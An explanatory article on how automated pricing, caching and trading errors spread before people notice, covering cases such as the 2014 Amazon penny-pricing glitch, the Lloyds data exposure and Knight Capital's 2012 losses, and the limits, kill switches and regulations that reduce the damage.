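# Pricing errors and data leaks in fast automated systems, and how the damage is limited

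## How an automated error grows before anyone notices

Shops, banks and phone companies use automated pipelines for much of their daily work. These are chains of software steps that turn data into actions without a person approving each one. A pipeline might change a price on a website, credit an account or send a page of customer data to somebody's phone. Occasionally a pipeline misfires, meaning that it carries out a wrong action as if it were right, with no attacker involved.

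A single automated error usually does little damage, about as much as a shop clerk mislabeling one item. But software that gets one price wrong will often get the next one wrong for the same reason, and it continues at full speed until somebody stops it. In 2014, a fault in a repricing tool listed thousands of items on Amazon for a penny, and more recently a phone company exposed summaries of customers' calls to strangers. An error's blast radius is how far it can reach, counted in customers, products, records or systems.

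### From a price feed to an order

Amazon offers a free repricing tool to the merchants who sell through its site. It is ordinary software that runs on fixed rules, and Amazon's *Automate pricing* describes most of the steps:

1. The seller picks a rule, such as staying below the lowest competing price, and enters a minimum price for each product. Amazon requires the minimum; a maximum is optional.
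2. The tool picks up a change in the data, for example a competitor's new price or a shift in the seller's own sales.
3. It computes a new price and publishes it, usually in less than 15 minutes.
4. A shopper sees the price and places an order.
5. The shop's software takes the payment and passes the order to a warehouse.

The seller looks during step 1, and perhaps again days later, when comparing the tool's 30-day history with the sales reports. In between, the first person to see a wrong price may well be a shopper, who has little reason to report a bargain. The tool is partly meant to let sellers step back, and Amazon quotes a merchant who praises it for letting them be "more hands off". Amazon also limits how many price updates a seller can make each day, but the tool's changes do not count toward that limit.

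The minimum price is the main protection here, but it also depends on data. Adobe's *Intelligent Repricing Rule* describes repricing software that lets the seller tie the minimum to a field in the product catalogue, such as the item's cost. If someone enters the wrong cost, the minimum will be wrong too.

### From a request to a record on the screen

When a customer taps "transactions" in a banking app, the app sends the bank's server a request and proof of who is asking. The server fetches the record from a database and sends it back for the app to display. Engineers look at this process when they write and test the code, but after release, only the customer looks at any particular page.

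Many such pipelines include a cache, a temporary store of answers that saves a server from computing them again. The cache matches each request to a stored answer using a "cache key". *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, defines this key as at least the type of request and the web address. Two customers who both ask for "my account" may send the same address, so the standard bars a cache that serves many users from storing a page marked private. Such a cache also must not reuse the answer to a request that carries login credentials in the standard header unless the server has expressly allowed it. These safeguards work only if each server labels its pages correctly.

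A cache can also go wrong in ways that no label prevents. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes one such fault from 2023. OpenAI's servers talked to a cache over a pool of shared connections, and each connection worked like a queue, with requests going in and answers coming out in order. If a user cancelled a request after it had gone in but before its answer came out, the answer stayed behind, and the next person to use that connection could receive it. Usually the leftover answer was the wrong kind of data, and that person got an error message. Sometimes it was the right kind, and they saw a normal-looking page with someone else's data.

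At one in the morning a change to the server sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. For nine hours some paying subscribers could see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address and the last four digits of a card. OpenAI said that 1.2% of the subscribers active in that window may have had their data exposed, but thought that far fewer had their data seen by anyone. The fault was in the ordinary software around the language model, not in the model itself.

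Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, had a similar but larger failure on 12 March 2026, also in ordinary software. A defect in an overnight update meant that customers who requested their transactions within fractions of a second of each other could see each other's, according to a bank executive's letter quoted by Computer Weekly. The fault lasted from 03:28 to 08:08, according to TechRadar's *Lloyds admits nearly half a million banking customers affected by account glitch*. Kalia (2026), in *Nearly half a million customers hit by Lloyds IT glitch*, reported that it exposed the data of up to 447,936 customers, including account details and national insurance numbers. Spread evenly over the 280 minutes, that is about 1,600 customers a minute.

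Neither fault reliably produced an error message. A server that sends someone another person's page still records the request as successful, so an alarm that counts failed requests may not go off.

### Rules, models and agents

Three kinds of software can make the decisions in a pipeline. A fixed rule gives the same output for the same input, and a person can read it. A learned model, such as one that predicts a product's selling price, bases its outputs on patterns in past data and has no single line that someone could check. An AI agent is built on a language model and takes actions through software tools or advises staff on what to do.

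Errors enter fixed-rule systems and AI agents in quite different ways. Engineers can test a fixed rule against its edge cases. With agents, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions in advance, because agents are designed to be flexible. Once an error gets in, though, it does damage in the same way. An order system accepts a price of one penny whether a rule, a model or an agent produced it, and it accepts the next one just as fast. Clean-up probably does differ, because a broken rule tends to make the same mistake everywhere, so a single database search can find every instance, while an agent may go wrong in a new way each time.

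### The damage formula

The cost of a misfire depends on a handful of quantities:

**loss = wrong actions per minute × loss per action × (detection time + stopping time) × share that cannot be undone**

Detection time runs from the first wrong action until someone responsible knows of it. Stopping time runs from then until the wrong actions end. Reliability engineers use a similar formula. Brown's *Know thy enemy* describes how Google's engineers rank the risks to a customer's service. They add the average time to detect a fault to the average time to repair it, then multiply the sum by the number of times a year the fault is expected to occur and by the share of users it affects. The result is the expected number of bad minutes per year. The damage formula covers a single incident, so it leaves out frequency, and it adds money and reversibility.

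Suppose a shop's pipeline accepts 40 wrong orders a minute, and each loses the shop £25. Staff notice after 30 minutes and stop the pipeline 10 minutes later. By then it has accepted 1,600 wrong orders, for a loss of £40,000. If the shop can cancel half of them, the loss falls to £20,000.

If the system had a cap of 5 orders a minute, it would accept 200 wrong orders over the same 40 minutes, and with half of them cancelled the loss would fall to £2,500. Without a cap, noticing the error in 15 minutes instead of 30 would still leave a loss of £12,500.

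The terms are not quite independent, though. Staff may have noticed the problem because 1,200 strange orders had piled up, rather than because half an hour had passed. If so, that many orders would take four hours to accumulate under the cap, and the loss would rise back to £15,625. A cap therefore needs an alarm that goes off when orders reach it. The formula also assumes a steady order rate, so it underestimates the loss if news of a very low price spreads among buyers.

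### What each design measure acts on

| Measure | What it is | Term it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | A cap on how many actions, or how much value, a system may process in a given time | Wrong actions per minute |
| Price floor | A minimum price below which the system refuses to sell | Loss per action |
| Approval threshold | The size or risk above which an action waits for a person's consent | Loss per action, because the largest ones wait |
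| Staged release | Applying a change to a small share of users or machines first, and going on only if measurements stay normal | Wrong actions per minute, through a smaller blast radius |
| Kill switch | A control that halts an automated system at once | Stopping time |
| Rollback | Returning a system to its state before the error | Share that cannot be undone; also stopping time, if a recent change caused the fault |

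None of these works mainly on detection time. That takes monitoring, and monitoring has to measure the right thing.

Releasing software in stages limits the harm from an error but also makes the error harder to notice. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If only 5% of traffic goes to that version, the failure rate across the whole service is 1%, a twentieth of what a full release would cause. Errors at that rate are barely visible on a chart of all traffic, so engineers have to measure the new version separately to see them. A defect like the one at Lloyds would be even harder to catch this way, because it occurred only when two customers made requests at almost the same instant. If both had to be on the new version, a first stage with a twentieth of the customers would contain only about one four-hundredth of the possible pairs.

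Even so, it makes sense to focus on releases, since Google attributes most of its incidents to changes in software or settings. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a change to YouTube's caching settings that engineers were fairly sure was harmless. It went out everywhere at once and crippled the service for 13 minutes.

The same engineers call a kill switch a "Big Red Button" and want one ready before any risky change. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer responsible unplugged a desktop computer before the change could spread. The engineers also want people to practise using such controls in calm conditions. During a YouTube outage in 2016, according to Walcer and colleagues, staff tried a risky procedure for shedding load that set off a chain of further failures.

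Approval thresholds are the only measure in the table that puts a person back into the pipeline, which takes time and attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in an agent's long chain of steps, and recommends setting checkpoints according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and keeping human review for irreversible or high-impact ones. Human attention is limited, so a threshold set too low may add delay without catching much.

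### Reversible and irreversible errors

An error is reversible if the company can restore the earlier state of affairs at a cost it can bear. A wrong price is often reversible. Until the goods are dispatched, the order exists only as entries in the systems of the shop and its payment provider, so staff can cancel it and refund the money. Cancelling annoys customers, and the law may not always allow it. The error is also less likely to be reversible once a parcel has shipped.

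A disclosed record is different because rolling back the software can't undo what a stranger has already seen or saved. Lloyds issued a fix the same morning, but by then 114,182 customers had clicked through to the details of individual payments, which may have been someone else's. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Bank compensates another 1,625 customers after ‘alarming’ data breach* reports that the bank made goodwill payments totalling £201,000 to 5,250 people, about £38 each. The bank told members of parliament that it had found no increase in fraud among the affected customers. That is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from the bank's own analysis, and fraud is not the only harm that can follow when a stranger reads someone's payments.

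So for disclosures, the last term of the formula is close to 1, and the damage can only be reduced through the other terms. OpenAI took this approach when it fixed its bug, adding a check that the data coming out of the cache matches the user who requested it. Like a price floor, this check runs on every action at machine speed, before the action takes effect. Tools that act afterwards help much less, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same doubt about kill switches and rollbacks for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions.

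### Wiener's argument about speed

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people can lose control of a machine they have built because they act too slowly. They may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they make, but understanding takes time, and the machine may finish its task first. Their intervention then comes too late, as when a driver reacts to a wall that the car has already hit.

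Wiener also argued that being able to stop a machine is not enough, because people act on feedback and need to know that something is wrong. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with healthy muscles cannot stand up because they receive no signals about the position of their limbs. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In the damage formula, a kill switch shortens the stopping time but not the detection time.

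In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A factory is slower than a server, but its errors can still grow unnoticed if it works faster than news of the problem reaches someone.

Wiener concluded from this that if a machine's action is too "fast and irrevocable" for anyone to intervene, its users had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. He was thinking largely of machines that learn, and the advice fits them best. It helps less with a bank whose purpose was fine but whose code was faulty. The timing argument applies to both cases, but it rests on the premise that the action is fast and irrevocable, and designers can often change that.

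*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and defend software, takes this approach with an "action envelope". An accountable person decides in advance which actions the machine may take at full speed and within what bounds. Every action inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and any other action needs approval or is unavailable to the machine. For the shop with the wrong orders, one bound might be an hour's delay before dispatch, which would have kept all 1,600 orders in the warehouse until staff stopped the fault.

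## RepricerExpress: thousands of Amazon items priced at a penny, 2014

At about 7 p.m. on Friday 12 December 2014, RepricerExpress began sending Amazon wrong prices, many of them a single penny. Several small British shops that sold goods through Amazon's UK site used the program, made by a small company in Derry, to set their prices. It was ordinary rule-based software, not an AI model. An hour's delay before dispatch would have saved these shops a lot of money.

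### How repricing software works

A seller with a hundred thousand products cannot follow every rival's prices by hand, as Dana Popescu of the business school INSEAD points out in *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce* (INSEAD Knowledge). Repricing software works much like Amazon's own tool. It repeatedly reads rivals' prices, applies the seller's rule, such as "2% below the cheapest rival", and publishes the result. If the seller has set a minimum and a maximum price, the software moves any result outside that range to the nearest limit.

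Many of the rivals run similar software, so the price a program reads may be another program's response to its own earlier price. Small adjustments can then build on each other.

RepricerExpress promised to keep listings competitive "24/7 without constant attention", according to The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch*.

### The evening of 12 December

None of the sellers below learned of the fault from an alarm. Their accounts come from The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices* and Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*.

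| Seller | How the seller found out | Orders | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MB Housewares (toys and games) | A competitor phoned | 1,600 within the hour | More than £30,000 of goods already marked as dispatched |
| Kiddymania (fancy dress) | 150 orders arrived at once | 675 items by the end of the night | £15,000–20,000 |
| TV Village (televisions and phones) | A flurry of emails from Amazon about sales at 1p | 59 phones to a single customer | £1,500 of stock in that order |
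| Go2Games (video games) | Late, because staff were at their Christmas party | 220 orders shipped | About £11,000 |

RepricerExpress's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, told EcommerceBytes (*Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*) that new prices were correct again within about an hour of the first report. The fault began at about seven and the fix was in place by eight, so somebody must have reported it almost immediately.

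The fix did not correct the prices that Amazon was already showing. At 21:33 the company emailed customers to say it was still looking for the cause, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). At 23:08 it was replacing the wrong prices with the ones sellers had originally imported, and early on Saturday it called this work "largely complete". Some products were therefore mispriced for several hours, even though the software was working properly again by eight. One seller wrote on RepricerExpress's forum that his entire inventory had gone in under two hours.

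Sellers who noticed the error early could stop the sales on their own. The owner of MB Housewares took his shop offline. Another seller spotted a strange order by chance and set the available quantity of the affected items to zero, according to a reader's comment on the trade site ChannelX (2014).

### Which orders Amazon could cancel

Amazon said it had cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders immediately, at no cost to the sellers. Most of the rest were for items sold through Fulfilment by Amazon, a service that stores sellers' stock in Amazon's warehouses and packs and ships each order automatically. Sellers who pack their own parcels would probably notice a £100 costume selling for a penny before they posted it, but Amazon's warehouses had no such check and processed orders through the night.

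Amazon also struggled to stop the orders. The 59 phones went out 24 hours after the owner of TV Village had called to stop them. Some penny orders were still leaving on Monday afternoon, almost 72 hours after the fault, according to a Guardian article that Manchester Digital reprinted as *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*. Fortune cited a seller who said Amazon had managed to cancel the orders not marked for urgent shipping.

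Go2Games would have lost over £350,000 if every order had gone through. It lost about £11,000, or 3% of that, because it kept little of its stock with Amazon. The 220 orders that shipped contained goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59.

Cancelling orders also hurt sellers, because Amazon scores them partly on cancellations and customer feedback. One seller told Business Insider (*Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p*, 2014) that his account had gone from "excellent" to "poor" within hours, and he expected to lose orders for months. RepricerExpress said Amazon had promised not to penalise anyone for the fault, but sellers still had to ask Amazon to discount each bad review.

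The consumer advocate Richard Lloyd told Channel 4 News that British shops do not usually have to honour an obvious pricing error. Courts and customers do not always agree, as with the €15 iPads that MediaWorld sold in 2025. Sellers mostly depended on goodwill to recover parcels that had already gone out. Go2Games published an appeal, and some customers sent their games back. Amazon referred sellers to RepricerExpress for compensation, but RepricerExpress had not offered any by the following Monday. Some sellers had hired lawyers by then, although they worried that the claims would bankrupt RepricerExpress.

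### How many items?

The largest estimate, up to 75 million items and around 2,000 sellers, comes from Feedvisor, which sells a competing product. It is probably too high, and the Guardian's "thousands of items" is a safer figure. The day before Business Insider published Feedvisor's estimate, Ben-David (2014) wrote of "hundreds" of sellers in *Nightmare Amazon-Repricing-Glitch Before Christmas*, on Feedvisor's own site. RepricerExpress advertised just over 2,025 customers, according to Packet Storm's *Amazon glitch leads to items being sold for almost nothing*. For the estimate to be right, the fault would have had to hit nearly all of them, at an average of 37,500 items each. Many of these firms worked from a garage or a spare bedroom, and the seller who commented on ChannelX had found only part of his stock at 1p.

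### Two accounts of the cause

RepricerExpress said only that a problem had caused it to send incorrect prices to Amazon, and two days later it was still investigating. Press accounts of the cause differ. Fortune described a self-reinforcing loop in which the software kept lowering prices until they reached a penny. Popescu similarly wrote that a rule to price slightly below competitors ran without anyone controlling it. Channel 4 News reported instead that the goods went on sale at "minimum prices", which suggests that the program went straight to the lowest price it held for each product.

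A loop in which two programs take turns undercutting each other by a penny would need 1,298 cuts to bring a £12.99 board game down to 1p. To do that in an hour, the programs would have to make a cut about every three seconds. Bigger cuts would get there sooner, but the loop should still have stopped at each seller's minimum price, unless the minimum was missing or the program didn't apply it.

A jump to minimum prices would explain the speed. It also fits an order at MB Housewares, where a customer bought 95 of those £12.99 games for 99p each rather than a penny. It does not explain why so many of the minimums were a penny. Sellers may have entered token values, or the program may have lost the real minimums. The second explanation seems more likely, but the company's statement is compatible with both.

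### *The Making of a Fly*

Two pricing programs formed a loop in 2011, and a biologist recorded the prices in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). Eisen's colleague had gone to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies on Amazon were listed at $1,730,045.91 and about $2.2 million.

The sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each used software that tracked the other's price. Once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, which would explain the markup.

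One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

**0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684**

or a rise of about 27%. The prices that Eisen recorded fit this very closely. Starting from profnath's $1,730,045.91, the two rules predict that bordeebook would be asking $3,536,674 after two more rounds, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Another eight rounds give a price within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook's copy reached on 18 April. Then profnath noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). The next day its price was $106.23, and bordeebook's program duly followed with $134.97. Unless profnath had also changed its rule, the climb would have started again.

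If the price had started at about $135, it would have taken 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to reach the peak. Nobody had much reason to check it, because a price that is far too high stops customers from ordering, and the sellers lost at most a sale or two. The penny prices of 2014 caused damage within hours because they attracted customers.

In a loop like this, prices climb if the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. If each seller priced at 0.9983 times the other, the price would fall by only about 0.34% a round and take around 200 rounds to halve.

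Many loops settle by themselves, and Popescu's study of simple repricing rules found that well-chosen ones helped the market reach an equilibrium. Under one of these rules, a seller with better ratings than its rival charges a fixed amount plus a percentage of the rival's price. Suppose that seller charges £5 plus half the rival's price, and the rival charges 2% less than the seller. Wherever the two prices start, they will settle at about £9.80 and £9.61, because each round roughly halves their distance from those levels.

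People can also exploit these loops. One ChannelX commenter described a man who called in to a radio programme after the penny sales. The man used no repricing software, but he would lower his prices so that his rivals' software would lower theirs too. Once the rivals had sold out at a poor margin, he raised his prices again.

### Floors, ceilings and limits on each step

A working price floor would have prevented the penny sales, and a price ceiling would have kept the book's price below a sensible maximum. A program can enforce either limit with a single comparison before it publishes a price. Popescu writes that almost all repricing tools let the seller set both.

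A seller can also limit how far a price may move in one step. A 10% limit would block a drop from £12.99 to a penny, but it is less effective against a slow spiral. If the fly book had risen by 10% a day instead of 27%, it would still have gone from $135 to over $17,000 in those 51 days. The limit gives people more time to notice, but the price keeps rising until it reaches a ceiling.

One of Amazon's price ceilings is six times the recent sales price or $200, whichever is higher, according to SellerEngine's *Amazon Price Alerts Explained* (2021). That ceiling would probably have kept the fly book's price from reaching millions, because nobody was paying that much and the recent sales price would have stayed low.

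These limits don't depend on how a program arrives at a price, so they would also work if a language model set the prices, as one did in Anthropic's office shop in 2025.

### Amazon's price checks since 2015

A similar fault at a repricing service had reportedly affected 100 merchants in 2012. By 2014 Amazon had a system for spotting suspicious prices, but sellers could opt out of it. Doherty advised them after the penny sales to leave it on, which suggests that some of his customers had turned it off. Amazon UK had announced a stricter policy a week before the sales. From 14 January 2015, according to EcommerceBytes, sellers could no longer opt out of every check at once and had to set a minimum and a maximum price for each product. If they did not, Amazon would apply its default rules.

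A seller who uses outside software now has two sets of price limits, one in the repricing program and one in the seller's Amazon account. *Potential pricing errors*, a help page from Repricer.com (the new name of RepricerExpress), explains that changing one does not change the other. If the program sends a price outside the limits in the Amazon account, Amazon deactivates the listing until the seller corrects it. If the seller has set no limits there, Amazon uses its own estimate of a reasonable price. SellerEngine says this estimate can draw on the average selling price over the past 60 days, the price of the offer Amazon currently features, and prices on other sites.

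Deactivating a listing is a cautious response, since the seller loses some orders but keeps the stock, but it is a nuisance when the price is correct. In *Listing deactivated due to potential pricing error*, a thread on Amazon's seller forum, an Amazon moderator recommends a minimum price equal to the item's cost plus Amazon's fees plus the smallest profit the seller wants. A shop clearing old stock at a loss has to go below that. Another Amazon employee, replying to Seller_jHggFW7LaGppi, confirmed that the minimum must be lower than the sale price, so the shop has to lower its minimum before the clearance and remember to raise it afterwards.

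Amazon's own price estimates also cause problems. In *Listing de-activated due to potential high pricing error*, a seller complained that Amazon had blocked a product with a list price of £149 because it thought the right price was £50. Another seller replied that £50 was Amazon's own last price, in April. The seller who started *Fix Potential Low Price Error, But Price Isn't Low* had thousands of inactive listings even though their prices were within the limits.

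False alarms like these give sellers a reason to weaken the floor. SellerEngine suggests that sellers with many blocked listings upload "a very low minimum ($.01) and a very high maximum". This stops the blocks, but it also permits the penny prices of December 2014. Aura, another repricing company, advises against storing limits in the Amazon account because they may conflict with Aura's own. A seller who follows that advice is protected only by Aura's limits and Amazon's estimate.

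The estimate does not seem to catch every pricing error. In *Amazon pricing glitch has caused a £50,000+ loss*, a seller described raising a price to £199.99 and finding it listed at £19.99 five minutes later. Customers had already bought all 330 units in about 40 orders, for a loss of £59,400. Other sellers doubted parts of the story and suspected a typing error, but they soundly advised setting a realistic minimum price and capping the number of units per order, which is a simple rate limit. In *Bots Exploit 1-Minute Pricing Error*, a seller had listed a £599 product at £10, for what he thought was one minute, to see how Amazon's fees would change. Customers bought 30 units, and 18 of them shipped.

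A sensible floor can also fail if the program compares it with the wrong number. This happened after RepricerExpress had become Repricer.com. Sellers in *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper* reported that Amazon's data feed had started to show a postage charge, often £4.49, on products that Amazon delivered free. Repricer.com's minimum includes postage, so if a seller's minimum was £6, the program would list the item at £1.51 because the £4.49 charge brought the total to £6. The customer paid no postage, so the seller got only £1.51. One seller in *Possible Pricing Error*, who used a different repricing program, sold £6 items for 67p and had more than 300 sales before he stopped it.

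The minimum in the Amazon account does not include postage, so the false charge should not have affected it. The same seller said in *Anyone else have lots and lots of orders last night* that he had since tested this second minimum, and it worked. He put his losses at £3,000 to £5,000.

### H-E-B's free groceries, July 2026

A price floor doesn't prevent losses if the price is right but the shop never collects the money, which may be what happened at H-E-B, a Texas supermarket chain, at the beginning of July 2026. Shoppers said on social media that their online orders had gone through without payment, and some claimed to have received thousands of dollars' worth of food, according to IBTimes UK's *H-E-B Free Grocery Glitch Sparks Chaos* (2026). As the news spread, H-E-B suspended online ordering, and videos showed employees putting food from cancelled orders back on the shelves.

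Rocha and Ibarra (2026) reported in *H-E-B resumes curbside, home delivery orders after self-imposed pause, spokesperson says* that ordering was open again on Thursday 2 July. The company called the suspension a "self-imposed pause" and said that neither a software crash nor a security breach caused it. It did not disclose the cause, so the shoppers' explanation and the kind of software involved remain unconfirmed.

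H-E-B's pause was in effect a kill switch, which the trading firm Knight Capital could have used during its 45 minutes of unintended trades in 2012. The pause affected customers across Texas, including those who would have paid as usual. Because H-E-B ran both the website and the shops that filled the orders, it could stop new orders and hold back groceries that customers had not yet collected. In 2014, RepricerExpress, Amazon and the sellers each controlled only part of the process, and Amazon's warehouses kept shipping penny orders for days after RepricerExpress had fixed its program.

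## Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unintended trades, and the limits that became law

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital spent 45 minutes making share trades that none of its customers had asked for, and lost more than $460 million. The software responsible contained no AI model. Knight's case is useful for retailers because the law requires brokers to limit their automated orders, while shops mostly decide for themselves whether to limit their pricing tools. The American rule was already in force when Knight's software failed.

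The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated the failure and set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that settled the case. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### The missing counter

Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to the stock exchanges. SMARS split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders that it could fill as shares became available. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. Unless the software counts the shares as they are filled, it will keep sending child orders after reaching 1,000.

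An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Two years later, its engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After the change, Power Peg would, if switched on, keep sending child orders after the customer's order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange program for trading small investors' orders, planned to start on 1 August. Knight's engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" switched on the new function on servers with the new code, but it still switched on Power Peg on any server with the old code, so reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code.

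SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the code on a few of them at a time, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. Releasing code in stages often exposes mistakes like this, but the exchange's program had not started yet, so there were probably no flagged orders to reveal this one.

### The morning of 1 August

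The first warning came at about 8:01, when some customers had sent orders for early trading and one of Knight's systems began emailing a group of staff about an error in SMARS, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording may also have reassured anyone who believed that Power Peg was gone.

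When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large number of shares was building up in the 33 Account, an internal account where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Nearly all of the 45 minutes therefore went on stopping the trades. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from.

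Knight's engineers looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This rollback made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers, and customers' orders written for the new code were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". The seven servers then began to send unintended orders as well.

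### What 45 minutes cost

The SEC's totals give the following averages over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds. An execution is a completed trade.

| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | About 4 million, from 212 customer orders | 1,480 a second, or nearly 19,000 per customer order |
| Shares traded | 397 million | About 99 per execution |
| Unwanted positions | $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short | $2.5 million a second |
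| Loss | More than $460 million | About $10 million a minute, or $115 per execution |

Selling short means selling shares that the seller does not own and will have to buy later. The pace probably increased once the fault had spread to more servers.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but no software enforced it. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed the limit in less than a second. Staff watched the account through a monitoring tool that didn't display limits or send alerts, so they had to remember each limit. The tool also lagged when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

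A shop can often cancel an order it has not yet dispatched, but each of Knight's trades had a buyer or seller on the other side. To get rid of its positions, Knight had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold short. Its own trading had also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight had probably bought many shares at prices its own orders had pushed up, and sold others at prices they had pushed down. Other investors got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise.

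### What the American rule requires

The SEC had adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's systems to check orders before they reach the market and reject any that fail. The broker has to control the financial checks itself and review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive has to certify them.

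| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit | Limits for some trading groups, which ignored orders still waiting to trade. No firm-wide limit that could block an order |
| Reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, either singly or over a short period | A price limit of 9.5% from the best current price. It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, such as the 212 |
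| Reject orders that look like duplicates | No comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it |
| Review the controls every year | Reviews that did not consider whether SMARS might malfunction |
| Annual certification by the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC found was not enough |

The most important gap was that no check added up the child orders and compared the total with the customer's order. Such a check would have stopped each loop once the customer had enough shares. A limit on the size of single orders would have let most of the child orders through, because each was small and probably looked normal by itself. The South Korean exchange Bithumb also lacked a check of its output against a known total when it credited customers with 620,000 bitcoins in 2026.

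Knight had the technology for automatic limits, since one of its trading groups used strategies that shut down if they lost too much. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders too.

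Knight's compliance department had concluded in 2011 that the firm met the rule. Its assessment mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which would not reveal a missing one. The rule did not prevent this failure, although one case is little evidence of how many others it has prevented.

According to an SEC press release (2013), this was the first time the agency had enforced the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

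The rule still applies. The SEC proposed amending it in June 2026, but according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the amendments are conforming changes to accompany the planned repeal of another rule. Brokers still make some of Knight's mistakes. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, reports recent cases of firms setting their limits at unreasonable levels. Others exempted certain types of order from their price checks, much as Knight's price limit did not cover orders for the opening auction.

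### What the European rules add

The American rule leaves much of the design to the broker. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific. It requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have these controls, among others:

- Price collars, which block orders outside a set price range. They do the same job as the price floor that would have stopped RepricerExpress's penny prices, but they work in both directions.
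- Maximum values and volumes for each order.
- A limit on the number of messages that a firm sends to an exchange to place, change or cancel orders.
- A throttle on repeated trading. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Alerts within five seconds of an unexpected event.
- A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

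The message limit and the throttle seem the most likely to have helped Knight, because they count actions instead of checking each one separately. An alert alone would have done less, because staff had seen the positions building up anyway, and at Knight's average pace five seconds was enough for 7,400 executions and a loss of about $850,000.

A kill function cancels only orders that have not yet traded. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned everything it had bought by then.

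Britain has kept its own version of the regulation, including the kill function, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Exchanges form a second layer of protection. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), published in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires trading venues to have policies for suspending a member's access and for cancelling orders and completed trades.

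The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's market regulator, reviewed firms' order controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. Most firms had the controls, but their setup and management varied and were "not always robust". The review led to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is guidance rather than law.

The briefing separates soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed, from hard blocks, which traders cannot override. Traders also must not get around a hard block by splitting one large order into several small ones. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones too. ESMA also expects firms to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order, a check that Knight lacked, to avoid "possible loops of the executing algorithm".

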